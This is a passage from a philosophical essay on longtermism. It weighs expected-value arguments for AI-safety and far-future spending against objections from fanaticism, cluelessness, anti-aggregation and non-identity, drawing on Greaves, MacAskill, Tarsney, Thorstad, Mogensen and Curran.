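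This seems right about donors. If 100,000 people each give $10,000, together they have spent the $1 billion, and it would be strange if each of them had acted fanatically in a project that was sensible as a whole.

The reply is less convincing about how many future lives are at stake. The 1-in-100,000 figure is the chance of averting a catastrophe, but the larger estimates of future population depend on a second unlikely event. Greaves and MacAskill say their low estimate of 10^18 lives corresponds, for instance, to a one-in-a-billion credence that humanity fills the Solar System with 10^27 lives. If so, the chance that $1 billion both averts a catastrophe and leads to that future is only about 1 in 10^14. Their restricted estimate of 10^14 lives avoids this difficulty, but the argument then depends on their conjectural figures for AI.

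### How long our influence lasts

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney accepts total utilitarianism and expected value, and asks whether our ability to predict the future shrinks faster than the stakes grow. Suppose a grant of $1 million slightly raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now. That benefit lasts only until a later event cancels it. A war might destroy the civilisation, or another intelligent species might have evolved to replace us if we had died out, so that from then on our survival made no difference. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events". If they happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), so our influence decays exponentially, much as if we discounted the future at the rate r.

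Tarsney chooses inputs unfavourable to longtermism. If the whole of humanity worked on nothing but survival for the next thousand years, it could surely raise its chance of surviving by at least one percentage point. A grant of $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^−14. If humanity stays on Earth and keeps producing six billion healthy years of life annually, the grant adds an expected 0.00012 healthy years for each year that its influence lasts. If nullifying events occur at an annual rate of r, that influence lasts 1/r years on average, so the grant's total value is about 0.00012/r. Spending the same money on public health in poor countries would produce about 10,000 healthy years. The longtermist grant does better only if r is below about 0.000000012, or less than one nullifying event every 83 million years.

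Space settlement makes it much easier for the grant to win. If people spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and the value at stake grows roughly in proportion. The grant then wins if r is below about 0.000135, or fewer than one nullifying event every 7,400 years. With one such event every 100,000 years, 99% of the value comes within about a million years, which is still fairly soon by cosmic standards.

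These thresholds depend on very cautious inputs. If $1 million instead lowered the risk by one in ten billion, and the Solar System came to hold a hundred times as much value as Earth does now, the grant would be the better option even without interstellar settlement, as long as r stayed below 0.006.

Uncertainty also strengthens the longtermist's case, because the best scenarios are so much better than the rest. Tarsney thinks we should give space settlement a probability of at least one in a thousand and, if it happens, give the same minimum probability to a nullifying rate of one per million years or lower. Those two assumptions alone make the grant at least 47 times as good as public health. Adding small probabilities of faster travel and of computers around each star that run happy minds raises the figure to about 160 billion.

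But this raises the problem of fanaticism again. Tarsney's minimum probability that all those assumptions hold is 1 in 10^14, which does not include the minute chance that the grant makes any difference. A reviewer of the paper suggested that the probability of the more exotic assumptions might be as low as 10^−1000. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident, but grants that such judgements are partly subjective. On more optimistic assumptions, the result depends on probabilities nearer one in a hundred million. Tarsney concludes that longtermism probably survives the challenge from unpredictability for those willing to maximise expected value even when it depends on tiny probabilities. For others, the case may require optimism about how long our influence lasts.

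### Why high risk lowers the value of safety

Many longtermists think humanity is in great danger. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high level of risk usually makes reducing that risk less valuable, contrary to what one would expect.

Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that each carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving this century is (1 − r), the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

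v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century, this comes to only four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it comes to 999.

Suppose we remove a fraction f of this century's risk, reducing it from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks as they were. If humanity gets through this century, it receives v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for later centuries, or v/r in total. The reduction raises the chance of getting through by fr, so the gain is fr × v/r, which is fv.

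The level of risk, r, cancels out because higher risk means there is more danger to remove this century, but also less of a future to save, given the dangers in later centuries. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life.

This makes a large difference to the case of Häggström's lunatic. If there are ten billion lives a century and a constant 20% risk, getting through this century is worth 50 billion lives. Eliminating a one-in-a-million danger then saves 50,000 lives in expectation, far fewer than Germany's 83 million. On a bare count of lives, the reduction in risk needed to justify the bombing rises from one in 1.2 million to about one in 600. Even at a constant risk of 0.1%, eliminating the danger saves only ten million lives in expectation.

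Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions. If later centuries are better or more populous than this one, reducing risk is worth more, but mainly when risk is already low. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, in units of v.

| Risk per century | Every century equally valuable | Value grows in proportion to time | Value grows with the square of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
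| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |
| 0.02% | 0.1 | 500 | 5 million |

Lowering the risk in every future century does not help a pessimist much either. If the risk is 20% per century and there is no growth, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth just over half a century of human life.

The pessimist's best reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that risk is high now but will become very low if we survive the next few centuries. Thorstad compares a weekend on which you have a 20% chance of dying each day with a whole year of such days. Spending heavily to survive the weekend makes sense if a long and happy life awaits you afterwards, but if you must last the year, you are almost certain to die whatever you do and might as well enjoy the time you have. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards,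 removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period instead lasts twenty centuries, the same reduction is worth less than half a century.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Ord and others hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they do not explain how this would cut the risk many times over within a few centuries. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses an economic model to argue that richer societies will spend more on safety. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists worry about technology, and it assumes that societies allocate resources optimally. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 this century. A hostile AI or an engineered disease might well reach the colonies too.

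Thorstad's result is a strong objection to anyone who combines high, lasting risk with astronomical stakes. But it is not decisive for someone who is unsure whether the time of perils is real. If risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that, with ten billion lives a century, eliminating the lunatic's one-in-a-million danger now saves about 80 million lives in expectation, almost as many as the bombing would kill. If the safe future might hold 10^24 lives, even a very small credence in reaching it restores the original conclusion. Thorstad's result therefore keeps the expected number of lives saved low only for people who will not act on such small credences.

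Thorstad sets aside another route to safety, in which advanced AI brings civilisation under a single authority that could manage existential risks. This outcome would suit the longtermist's calculations very well, but people worried about rule without consent would have good reason to fear it.

### Cluelessness

Even if our influence lasts, we may be unable to tell whether it does good or harm. IAI's *How effective altruism lost the plot*, an essay critical of longtermism, quotes the philosopher G. E. Moore's definition of duty as the action that will "cause more good to exist in the Universe than any possible alternative". But Moore also wrote, in a passage quoted by Tarsney, that our knowledge of causes is "utterly insufficient" for comparing the effects of two actions beyond a fairly short time. If both claims are true, nobody can identify the action that duty requires, so this seemingly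 demanding theory makes no specific demands.

James Lenman developed this objection in 2000. Even trivial acts, such as going shopping on one day rather than another, can change which people are born for centuries afterwards, and the effects of those people's lives will almost certainly outweigh anything the shopper could foresee. Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that in everyday cases these effects plausibly cancel out in expectation. Going shopping might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might staying at home, and we have no reason to think either more likely. We can therefore decide based on the effects we can foresee.

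That reply works for everyday consequentialism, but longtermists need some far-future effects that do not cancel out. Greaves and MacAskill argue that funding AI safety is unlike going shopping because it aims at a particular effect. It may fail or even backfire, but they think it would be too pessimistic to say that success is no more likely than harm.

Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, doubts that many decisions are like this. Large events often leave few lasting traces. Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, and half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences in population or poverty between the most and least heavily bombed areas. Even when an event does have lasting effects, we may be unable to judge them. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation,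 but it is still hard to say whether the change was for the better. Thorstad argues that when evidence is this thin, we should assign nearly symmetrical probabilities to good and bad long-run effects, so that they largely cancel out.

Thorstad allows some exceptions, such as the Space Guard Survey, which mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across for $70 million. We can see fairly clearly what such a survey does and why it might help. Thorstad estimates that it cost about $7 for each future life saved, assuming 10^13 lives to come. But this estimate appears to omit the chance of an impact, which Thorstad puts at one in 6,000 per century. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000 a life, roughly ten times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. The survey would match bed nets only if there were around 10^14 lives to come.

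If long-run effects usually cancel out, overreach is much harder to justify, because we would then judge an act by its immediate effects. A massacre or a coup does obvious harm at once, while its effects over a thousand years are about as hard to judge as those of the sack of Carthage.

### The medieval longtermist

Some of our ignorance is harder to model because we do not know what we have failed to consider. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who would probably not have realised how much good could come from bringing forward the scientific and industrial revolutions. Such a person might instead have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force. We may be making a comparable mistake.

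Greaves and MacAskill reply that this does not call for a different theory of choice. They are asking which acts are best given the evidence available at the time, and failing to think of a possibility is like lacking any other piece of information. People can also include a catch-all category for everything they have not thought of. Their argument needs only one option with large expected benefits for the far future, so it does not matter if better options have gone unnoticed.

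This is a reasonable defence of expected value as a way of choosing under ignorance, but it shouldn't reassure anyone worried about overreach. If forced conversion had the highest expected value on the best medieval evidence, a consequentialist who judges acts by that evidence must say that it was right. The catch-all category doesn't help if the unknown possibilities favour neither side, because the choice then depends on the known considerations alone. Recklessness makes the problem worse, since a believer who thinks eternal salvation is at stake can weigh an infinite good against any number of deaths.

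Even if the medieval longtermist's beliefs were unreasonable at the time, the medieval longtermist would presumably have disagreed, and we are no better placed to notice what we have overlooked. Thorstad adds that ignorance limits the options we can consider. Someone fleeing attackers down an alley may not realise that breaking a pipe would release steam and drive the attackers off. On many theories of rational choice, that person does nothing wrong by failing to break it. Likewise, the medieval longtermist could not choose to fund a scientific revolution that nobody had thought of, and violence may have looked best because there were so few known alternatives.

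### When the numbers disagree

Our ignorance also affects the probabilities we use. Greaves and MacAskill work out how pessimistic one would have to be about AI safety for their argument to fail. Suppose there are 10^14 future lives, the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.001%, and $1 billion of careful spending would remove 0.001% of that risk. The spending has a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting a catastrophe and saves 10,000 lives in expectation. This is 0.001 lives per $100, so bed nets do 25 times as much good for the same money.

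Greaves and MacAskill think this combination of figures is unreasonable, though they acknowledge that others will disagree. But if there are 10^24 future lives, the same pessimistic figures for AI give ten million lives per $100. A sceptic about AI spending must therefore also reject the largest population estimates, or refuse to let unlikely scenarios determine the result.

Some philosophers think that with so little evidence we should not settle on a single probability. They represent a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities, and call one act better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. If the set includes both the estimate of 100 lives per $100 and the estimate of 0.001, then neither AI safety nor bed nets is better. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable set would include the lower estimate, but they are more confident that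 nobody should adopt it as a single best estimate.

Another response to missing probabilities is to avoid options whose probabilities are unknown. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, and a donor with the same attitude might prefer bed nets to AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill consider this attitude irrational. They add that a donor who has it should care about how uncertain the world's prospects are, rather than how uncertain their own contribution is. Humanity's risk of extinction is already very uncertain, and they see no reason to think that preparing for pandemics makes it more so.

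If we have to use a wide set of probabilities, we lose the longtermist's guidance about where to give, along with the justification for overreach. Nobody could show that bombing Germany would be better for the far future, because some probabilities in the set would favour the bombing and others would not. But we might not be able to show that refraining is better either. If the long-run effects cancel out, the 83 million deaths make bombing worse. If those effects are vast, and are good on some probabilities and bad on others, the deaths may be too few to make bombing worse on every probability in the set. If neither bombing nor refraining is better than the other, and no third option is better than both, a consequentialist must count both bombing and refraining as right.

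## Whether we must do what is best when the stakes are very high

Even if the far future does hold most of the expected value we can affect, the charge of implication still depends on its second step, that we ought to do what is best when so much is at stake. Consequentialists already accept this step, because they think we ought to do what is best whatever the stakes. Greaves and MacAskill also want to persuade non-consequentialists.

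### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Greaves and MacAskill's first premise, the stakes principle, is that one ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraint applies, and any prerogatives on the other side are comparatively minor. Their second premise is that the most important decisions people face today meet all three conditions. Together, these premises imply that one ought to choose a near-best option in those decisions. If axiological strong longtermism is true, the near-best options are those that are near-best for the far future, so deontic strong longtermism follows.

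The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of the premises. The stakes principle is modest, since someone can accept it and still believe that torture is wrong whatever it would achieve, or that parents may always save their own child. Greaves and MacAskill compare it to a principle that Peter Singer defended in 1972, that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. They also point out that it would be strange for morality to ignore the stakes altogether. Kant held that one may not lie even to save a friend's life, and most people think he was wrong because so much depends on the lie. In wartime, people plausibly lose some of their usual freedom to consume luxuries, live with their families or keep out of danger.

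The second premise is clearest for someone choosing a career and for a donor who has decided how much to give but not where. Moving a donation from one charity to another violates nobody's rights and costs the donor nothing extra. How much of an income or a national budget should go to the far future is a harder question. Greaves and MacAskill say that the stakes are very high at least on their main and low estimates of 10^24 and 10^18 future lives, but they do not say this of their restricted estimate of 10^14. The duty may therefore depend on scenarios of space settlement and digital minds that anyone wary of tiny probabilities would prefer to leave out.

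The argument's condition about side-constraints prevents it from justifying the bombing of Germany. But it does bear on one form of overreach, the neglect of present need. A donor who funds AI research instead of bed nets violates no side-constraint, as philosophers usually understand the term, even though children will die whom the nets would have saved.

### Jones and the World Cup

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen tests the principle against Transmitter Room, a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under electrical equipment at a television station and is receiving painful shocks. We can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we ought to free him at once, however many viewers are watching.

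The viewers' enjoyment is surely good, though, and it adds up. Suppose that an hour of Jones's pain is as bad as a million spoilt hours of football. If a billion people are watching, leaving him there for an hour does a thousand times as much good as harm. Adding viewers can increase the value at stake without limit, but it doesn't change our duty to Jones.

Mogensen was answering the 2019 version of the longtermist paper, in which Greaves and MacAskill argued mainly about a philanthropist, Shivani, who has $10,000 to spend on improving the world. As Mogensen states it, the principle was broader then, holding that constraints and prerogatives tend to become insignificant when the stakes are high. The conditions in the 2021 version make the principle safer in general, but they do not resolve the Jones case. Nobody is attacking or using Jones, so leaving him where he is violates no ordinary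 side-constraint. Neither rescuing him nor leaving him requires a sacrifice from us. All the conditions therefore hold, and the principle still implies that we should let the match run.

One could protect the principle by counting the stakes as "very high" only when they outweigh every competing consideration. Mogensen observes that the principle would then be true by definition, but we could never tell from the amount of value at stake whether it applied.

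Another response is to deny that leaving Jones to suffer is the better outcome. Perhaps no number of spoilt evenings is as bad as an hour of agony, in which case saving him is both best and obligatory. Mogensen replies with a spectrum argument. If, instead of relieving Jones, we could relieve a large crowd whose pain is only slightly less intense, that would surely be better. It would be better still to relieve a much larger crowd whose pain is slightly milder again. We can continue until we reach an enormous crowd whose only harm is missing some football. If each of these outcomes is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, then sparing the football fans is better than sparing Jones.

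It looks as though the same series should show that we *ought* to spare the fans, since at each step we ought to help the larger crowd. Mogensen blocks this by arguing that "ought to choose over" is not transitive, using an example about a runaway train that he takes from Johann Frick and Frances Kamm. Consider three options:

- do nothing, and the train kills five people;
- divert the train, and it kills one person on another track;
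- push that one person into the train's path, which stops it but leaves them with a life barely worth living.

"Ought to choose over" is not a transitive relation. Suppose a train is heading toward five people. You ought to divert it rather than let them die, and you ought to let them die rather than push someone in front of it. If the relation were transitive, it would follow that you ought to divert the train rather than push. But diverting it would kill the person who would survive being pushed, without benefiting anyone else, so this cannot be right.

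The example works because the case against pushing someone depends on the alternative. Pushing a person who would otherwise be unharmed uses them to save others, while pushing a person who would otherwise die saves their life. The value of an outcome does not seem to depend in this way on what else we could have done, so "better than" is much more plausibly transitive, although a few philosophers deny that it is.

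The series of cases between Jones and the football fans doesn't involve pushing anyone into harm's way, so it must have a different explanation. The usual explanation is that a lesser harm can compete with a greater one only if the two are close enough in seriousness. Pain slightly milder than Jones's can compete with his, but missing a match can't. Each crowd's claim can therefore compete with those of its neighbours in the series, even though the last crowd's claim can't compete with Jones's.

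Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends the stakes principle, finds it puzzling to separate duty from preference. If we should prefer the outcome in which Jones stays trapped, we should presumably hope for it, and then we would have a duty to rescue him while hoping to fail. A non-consequentialist can reply that we should hope to rescue Jones, because what we should hope for depends on how we treat people as well as on the total of pleasure and pain. This reply seems reasonable, but it means that the total settles neither what we should want nor what we should do.

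Transmitter Room can support two conclusions. The weaker is that we *may* save Jones, and Mogensen needs only this to refute a duty to do what is best. Most philosophers who discuss the case draw the stronger conclusion that we *must* save him, so it would be wrong to sacrifice him for the viewers.

### A one-in-two-million claim

A longtermist may object that future people stand to lose far more than an hour of football. But a typical longtermist project gives each of them only a tiny chance of a large benefit, which one could regard as a small benefit. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, uses this idea to argue that those who refuse to add up small claims against Jones should also refuse to add up the claims of future people.

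In Curran's central example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay to treat ten patients, who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly survive with it, or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and his donation would halve that risk. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment.

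Curran considers two ways of measuring the strength of the claims on each side. One is to look at the choice before the event (*ex ante*) and measure how much it improves each particular person's prospects. Each patient gains near-certain survival, while each citizen gains a one-in-two-million reduction in the risk of death. If we compare claims one pair at a time, as strict opponents of aggregation do, the patients win easily.

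Many philosophers prefer a mixed view, on which we may add up lesser claims if they are serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. It seems right to save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one person from death. Curran takes a test of relevance from Alex Voorhoeve's work. A lesser harm is relevant to a greater one only if you could permissibly refuse to suffer the lesser harm to save somebody else from the greater. In one example, Harry sees a child choking across a fairly dangerous road and can reach the child only by running a very small risk that a car will kill him. Most people think he must cross. Tiny risks of death therefore fail the test, so we may not add up the citizens' claims to outweigh those of the patients.

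Alternatively, we can consider the claims of whoever would end up suffering the harm (*ex post*), and discount them by how little the act changes the chance of that harm. This may seem more favorable to longtermists. If the citizens' risks were independent, like the risk of catching an ordinary disease, we could expect about fifty more people to die without the donation, and Arthur could cite those deaths when explaining his choice to the patients. But an AI catastrophe would kill all 100 million or nobody, so Arthur can be almost sure that nobody else will die as a result if he treats the patients. He must therefore discount each potential victim's claim by 99.99995%.

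The same reasoning applies to Greaves and MacAskill's choice between spending $1 billion on AI safety and spending it on bed nets. The AI safety spending would, on their figures, lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, while the bed nets would save about 250,000 children. On Curran's view, the number of people in the far future cannot justify choosing AI safety over bed nets, because each of them still has a claim to only a 1-in-100,000 improvement.

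This does not depend on whether the people affected live in the future. The people in Arthur's threatened country could all be alive today, and Curran grants for the sake of argument that future people have the same kind of claims on us as anybody else. Our lack of control over what happens to future people weakens their claims. A high risk does not strengthen those claims, because their strength depends on how much we can reduce the risk. Curran allows exceptions for projects that would almost certainly work, such as leaving money in trust, and perhaps for future people who would be very badly off.

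### Vaccines and volcanoes

Mogensen, who rejects the stakes principle, doesn't think weak claims are the longtermist's real problem. Suppose we can either save one particular patient or vaccinate a population, which will save millions of people we cannot identify in advance. If a certain benefit to one person always outweighs tiny chances of benefiting others, we must save the patient. Mogensen thinks no one should take that view seriously.

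In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Heikkinen (2022) disagrees with Mogensen about how much aggregation matters. In his example, Sarah can give $1 million to GiveDirectly, which would distribute it to about a thousand very poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose fundamental research on AI has a very small chance of greatly benefiting an enormous number of future people. Heikkinen argues that opponents of aggregation should tell her to give to the households. He adds that extinction is an especially awkward case for longtermists. Coming into existence may be a benefit, but plausibly a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty, so possible people's claims are weakened by the size of the benefit as well as its low probability.

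But Heikkinen also accepts Mogensen's point about vaccines. Following Frick, he treats the strongest individual claim as one consideration among several, so a large enough number of statistical lives can outweigh one identified life. He therefore has to assume that in Sarah's case the research has a higher expected value than the cash, but not an overwhelmingly higher one. This is a large concession, because if numbers can ever outweigh a certain benefit, one would expect them to do so when the far future is at stake. Longtermists think the difference is overwhelming, and on an estimate of 10^24 lives it would be.

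Curran's *ex post* measure avoids the vaccine problem without this concession, since the risks of an ordinary disease are largely independent and a vaccination campaign can be expected to save people. But it has other difficulties. Frick imagines two ways to protect a million children who will otherwise die. One vaccine fails in 1% of cases at random. The other always works against the disease but kills the 10,000 children known to carry a certain gene. Ten thousand children die either way, so the vaccines are equally good on an *ex post* view, although most of us would choose the first.

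In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran raises a more damaging case against her own argument. A volcano above a city of ten million people has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing everyone. The government can either pay for engineering works that would remove the danger, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, or cure a patient called Donald. The volcano will kill everybody or nobody, and the works would improve each citizen's chance of survival by only one in 2,000. That is a thousand times as much as each citizen gains in Arthur's case, but still far less than Donald gains from his cure, so by Curran's reasoning the government must save Donald, which is very hard to believe. Curran is writing about contractualism, Scanlon's theory that an act is right if it is permitted by principles that no one could reasonably reject, but the difficulty extends to other theories that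 compare individual claims in this way.

The first of Curran's two replies is to judge whole programmes instead of single projects. One flood barrier may never be needed, but a national programme of flood defences will very probably save somebody, so we can justify it to the patients who lose out. We could never assemble enough projects against far-future catastrophes to make success similarly likely. Curran admits that this reply has gaps. A programme with a 70% chance of saving lives still seems worth having, but a strict contractualist cannot treat a 70% chance of rescue as equal to a certain one. Worse, a useless project could become justifiable simply by being added to a good programme.

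Curran's second reply is that the small probability has a different source in each case. Engineers know how to make buildings that survive earthquakes. They don't know when an earthquake will come, but over a long enough period one probably will, and then the work will save lives. With attempts to steer the far future, we doubt that the work will have the intended effect at all, and waiting longer doesn't make success more likely. The distinction is plausible, but it doesn't separate longtermist projects from all others. A lasting defence against asteroids looks more like earthquake engineering than like AI research, although Curran lists asteroids among the catastrophic risks her argument covers.

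At the end of *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran still thinks that a plausible theory should forbid us to let someone die to spare others a minor inconvenience, and that it should at least permit us to guard against catastrophes. But she is unsure whether any consistent theory can do both.

### Soldiers, voters and bed nets

Greaves and MacAskill have a more general reply to anyone who dismisses small chances. They consider a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, and people deciding whether to vote, join an important protest or cut their carbon emissions. In each case, the act makes only a tiny expected difference to any one other person. Yet in at least some of these cases people are required to act, and Greaves and MacAskill think the most natural explanation is that so much is at stake overall.

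In a footnote crediting an anonymous referee, they concede that none of the examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people. This concession matters because someone who opposes aggregation can still let millions of small claims add up when no weighty claim opposes them, as is usually the case when someone votes. The soldier is a harder case for the critics, because he risks his life for a very small improvement in each compatriot's prospects. One might explain his duty by fairness to those already fighting. Fairness could also explain a duty to vote or to reduce emissions, but it would not obviously give a philanthropist a duty to fund AI research.

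The footnote is less damaging if the alternative to longtermist spending is bed nets. A donor who buys nets does not save identified people either. If a net costs about $5, the $4,000 that saves a life buys 800 nets, so each child has a claim to a reduction in risk of about one in 800. That claim is still much stronger than any future person's. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $4,000 spent on AI safety lowers everyone's risk by one in 25 billion, so a child who sleeps under a net gains about thirty million times as much protection as any one beneficiary of the research. And since malaria kills some of the children rather than all or none, we can confidently expect 800 nets to save somebody. The case for bed nets is therefore stronger on either of Curran's measures, even though each child's claim is much weaker than that of one of Arthur's patients.

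### A limited duty to help

In *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best* (in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves and colleagues, 2025), Charlotte Unruh challenges an assumption behind the stakes principle. Greaves and MacAskill assume that we have a general duty to do good, which applies unless a side-constraint or a prerogative stands in its way. Unruh thinks that non-consequentialists can deny this. On her view, the duty to help others is limited by its nature. We must help often enough, but we may choose whom to help and how, and we need no excuse for not choosing whatever would do the most good.

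This draws on an older idea from the philosopher David Wiggins, who argued that a beneficent person helps a particular neighbour or cause because it matters in its own right, rather than simply to increase the amount of good in the world. Someone who helps in this spirit may have no special interest in the far future. Unruh suggests that if sacrifices for present people and for future people both go beyond duty, it is unclear what difference the size of the future makes.

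Chappell agrees that we should care about individuals rather than about a total. But he replies that if we care about each person, then each person's interests give us some reason to help, and it makes sense to help more people when we can. He describes someone drowning while you have your finger on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. It would be indecent to lift your finger without pressing, on the ground that your chosen cause is music, which the rescue would not advance. Helping is no burden here, so you need no prerogative to protect you from one, and freedom to choose whom to help looks like permission to let someone die for no reason.

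Suppose there is also a second button that supports the arts, and you can use only one of the two. Some people may think you could now permissibly choose the arts over saving the drowning stranger. But if the other button would instead prevent a genocide, it would again be indecent to choose the arts. Whatever freedom we have to favour our own causes seems to shrink as the stakes rise.

These cases are persuasive against an unlimited freedom to choose among good causes. They are less relevant to longtermism, because the first button is certain to work and each victim of the genocide has an overwhelming claim to be saved. If the first button instead had a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the genocide, and the second would save a child, Curran would say that we ought to press the second. Chappell's cases do not show that she is wrong.

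He also argues that the dispute about duty matters less than it seems, because good people want to act well and don't stop deliberating once they have found the minimum that morality requires. Even if Unruh is right that nobody has a duty to fund the best option, doing more good is still better, other things being equal, so a morally ambitious philanthropist would still want to know which option is best.

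This is a good answer to Unruh, since she leaves people free to help the far future. It also changes what longtermists are asking for, because if funding the far future is only admirable, others cannot fairly blame a nurse or a donor who chooses to help the living. But it does not answer the opponents of aggregation. As Heikkinen points out, if we are required to meet the strongest claim, the longtermist option may be forbidden, and no one can go beyond the call of duty by doing something forbidden.

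Our duties might also diverge from what is best if we owe more to people merely because they live sooner. Almost all moral philosophers reject this idea, but Lloyd defends it, at least for certain duties such as the duty to save. Lloyd compares it to the common belief that we have special obligations to some people. We can think a stranger's life is as valuable as a friend's and still have a stronger duty to save the friend. Similarly, one could think a life in the year 5000 is as valuable as one today but that we have a weaker duty to save it. How much this would weaken the case for longtermism depends on how quickly the duty declines with time, because even a small fraction of 10^24 claims is a great many.

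### People who would not otherwise exist

Mogensen traces the main gap between value and duty to Parfit's non-identity problem. Almost anything we do to shape the distant future also changes who is born. If we let the future go worse than it might have, the people who live in it will usually still have lives worth living. They could not complain that we made them worse off, because they would never have existed under the better policy.

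Mogensen's example is Hiroko, who plans to have a child. Because of an infection, any child she conceives now will be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who will be able to see. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers a person's welfare, and invites anyone who disagrees to substitute another condition. Most people think Hiroko ought to wait. Mogensen thinks waiting would be better but may not be obligatory.

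It seems permissible for her to have the blind child if her only alternative is to have no child. It also seems permissible for her to have no child if her only alternative is to have a sighted one. Why, then, may she not choose a blind child over a sighted one?

This is not a proof, because permissibility isn't transitive either. You may miss lunch with a friend to save a stranger at great risk to yourself, and you may stay at home playing video games rather than take that risk. But you may not miss the lunch to play video games. Mogensen argues that such reversals need explaining, and he finds no good explanation in Hiroko's case. We cannot say that requiring her to remain childless would be too demanding if we suppose that she would be equally happy either way. Nor does it help to say that waiting would provide the same benefits without the harm, because a doctor who can save only one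 of two patients need not choose the one who would recover without pain.

Many readers will still be more confident that Hiroko should wait than that every step in this argument is right. Mogensen suspects that this confidence depends on seeing blindness as below some normal level of human functioning. We don't usually think that parents must delay conception to have a child with better senses than normal. Most improvements in the far future would probably be more like giving a child better senses than like preventing blindness, since people then are likely to be richer and healthier than we are.

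Hiroko's choice involves one life, whereas longtermists point to trillions. Mogensen answers that if Hiroko may decline to wait once, she could presumably decline every time the choice recurred, and could plan in advance to do so. The total loss of value would grow without limit, but she would still have no duty to wait. This step is open to doubt, because even if you may turn down any particular request for help, it doesn't follow that you may plan to turn down every request for the rest of your life. Some things that are permissible once are not permissible repeatedly, as a defender of the stakes principle would expect.

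Mogensen borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert to explain how so much value could fail to create a duty. Reasons can justify an act that would otherwise be wrong, or they can require an act that would otherwise be optional, and a reason that is strong in one way may be weak in the other. The chance to save a stranger at great personal risk is strong enough to justify missing lunch but too weak to require you to give up your video games. Mogensen suggests that the happiness of people we might create is an extreme case, because it can justify creating them but can never require it. A couple who could have a happy child need not have one, but they may, even if it places some burden on the children they already have. We can, however, have a duty not to create a life full of suffering.

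Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If non-identity cancelled our duties to them, governments would have almost no obligation to act for their sake, which Greaves and MacAskill consider clearly wrong. This is a powerful objection to Mogensen's view, because most victims of climate change will presumably have lives worth living. One could try to explain the duty by saying that polluters do harm, whereas someone who doesn't fund AI research merely fails to help. But that requires explaining how pollution harms people who owe their existence to it, which is the non-identity problem again.

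If Mogensen is right, the duty to prevent extinction must come mainly from people already alive, and there are too few of them to establish the longtermist ranking. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of AI spending would save, in expectation, about 80,000 of the eight billion people now living, while the same amount spent on bed nets would save about 250,000.

### Permission to neglect the living

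Even if the far future cannot require us to help it, it might still excuse us for failing to help anyone else. On Mogensen's view, the power of future happiness to justify an act is proportional to how good the future lives would be. If one happy child can justify some burden on its existing siblings, 10^14 happy lives could apparently justify a great deal, including a decision to leave many poor people without aid that we would otherwise owe them. His non-identity argument protects people from having to serve the far future, but it doesn't protect them from neglect by those who choose to. (Whether reasons of this kind could also justify violating someone's rights is a separate question.)

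Unruh's view does little more to protect neglected people. If we may choose whom to help, we may choose future people, as long as we have no special duties to anyone we pass over. A rich philanthropist could ignore the poor altogether and still do enough good elsewhere.

Such neglect is wrong only under the objection from aggregation, which gives the person with the strongest claim a right to complain when we help others instead. Even then, that person is protected only if we can do little for the far future. If a policy could cut the risk of a global catastrophe from 20% to 10%, each person it protected would be ten percentage points more likely to survive. Many people would think it permissible to refuse a 10% risk of death to save a stranger, so by Curran's own test the claims of the billions of people protected could count against those of Arthur's patients.

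## How much the far future could demand of people alive now

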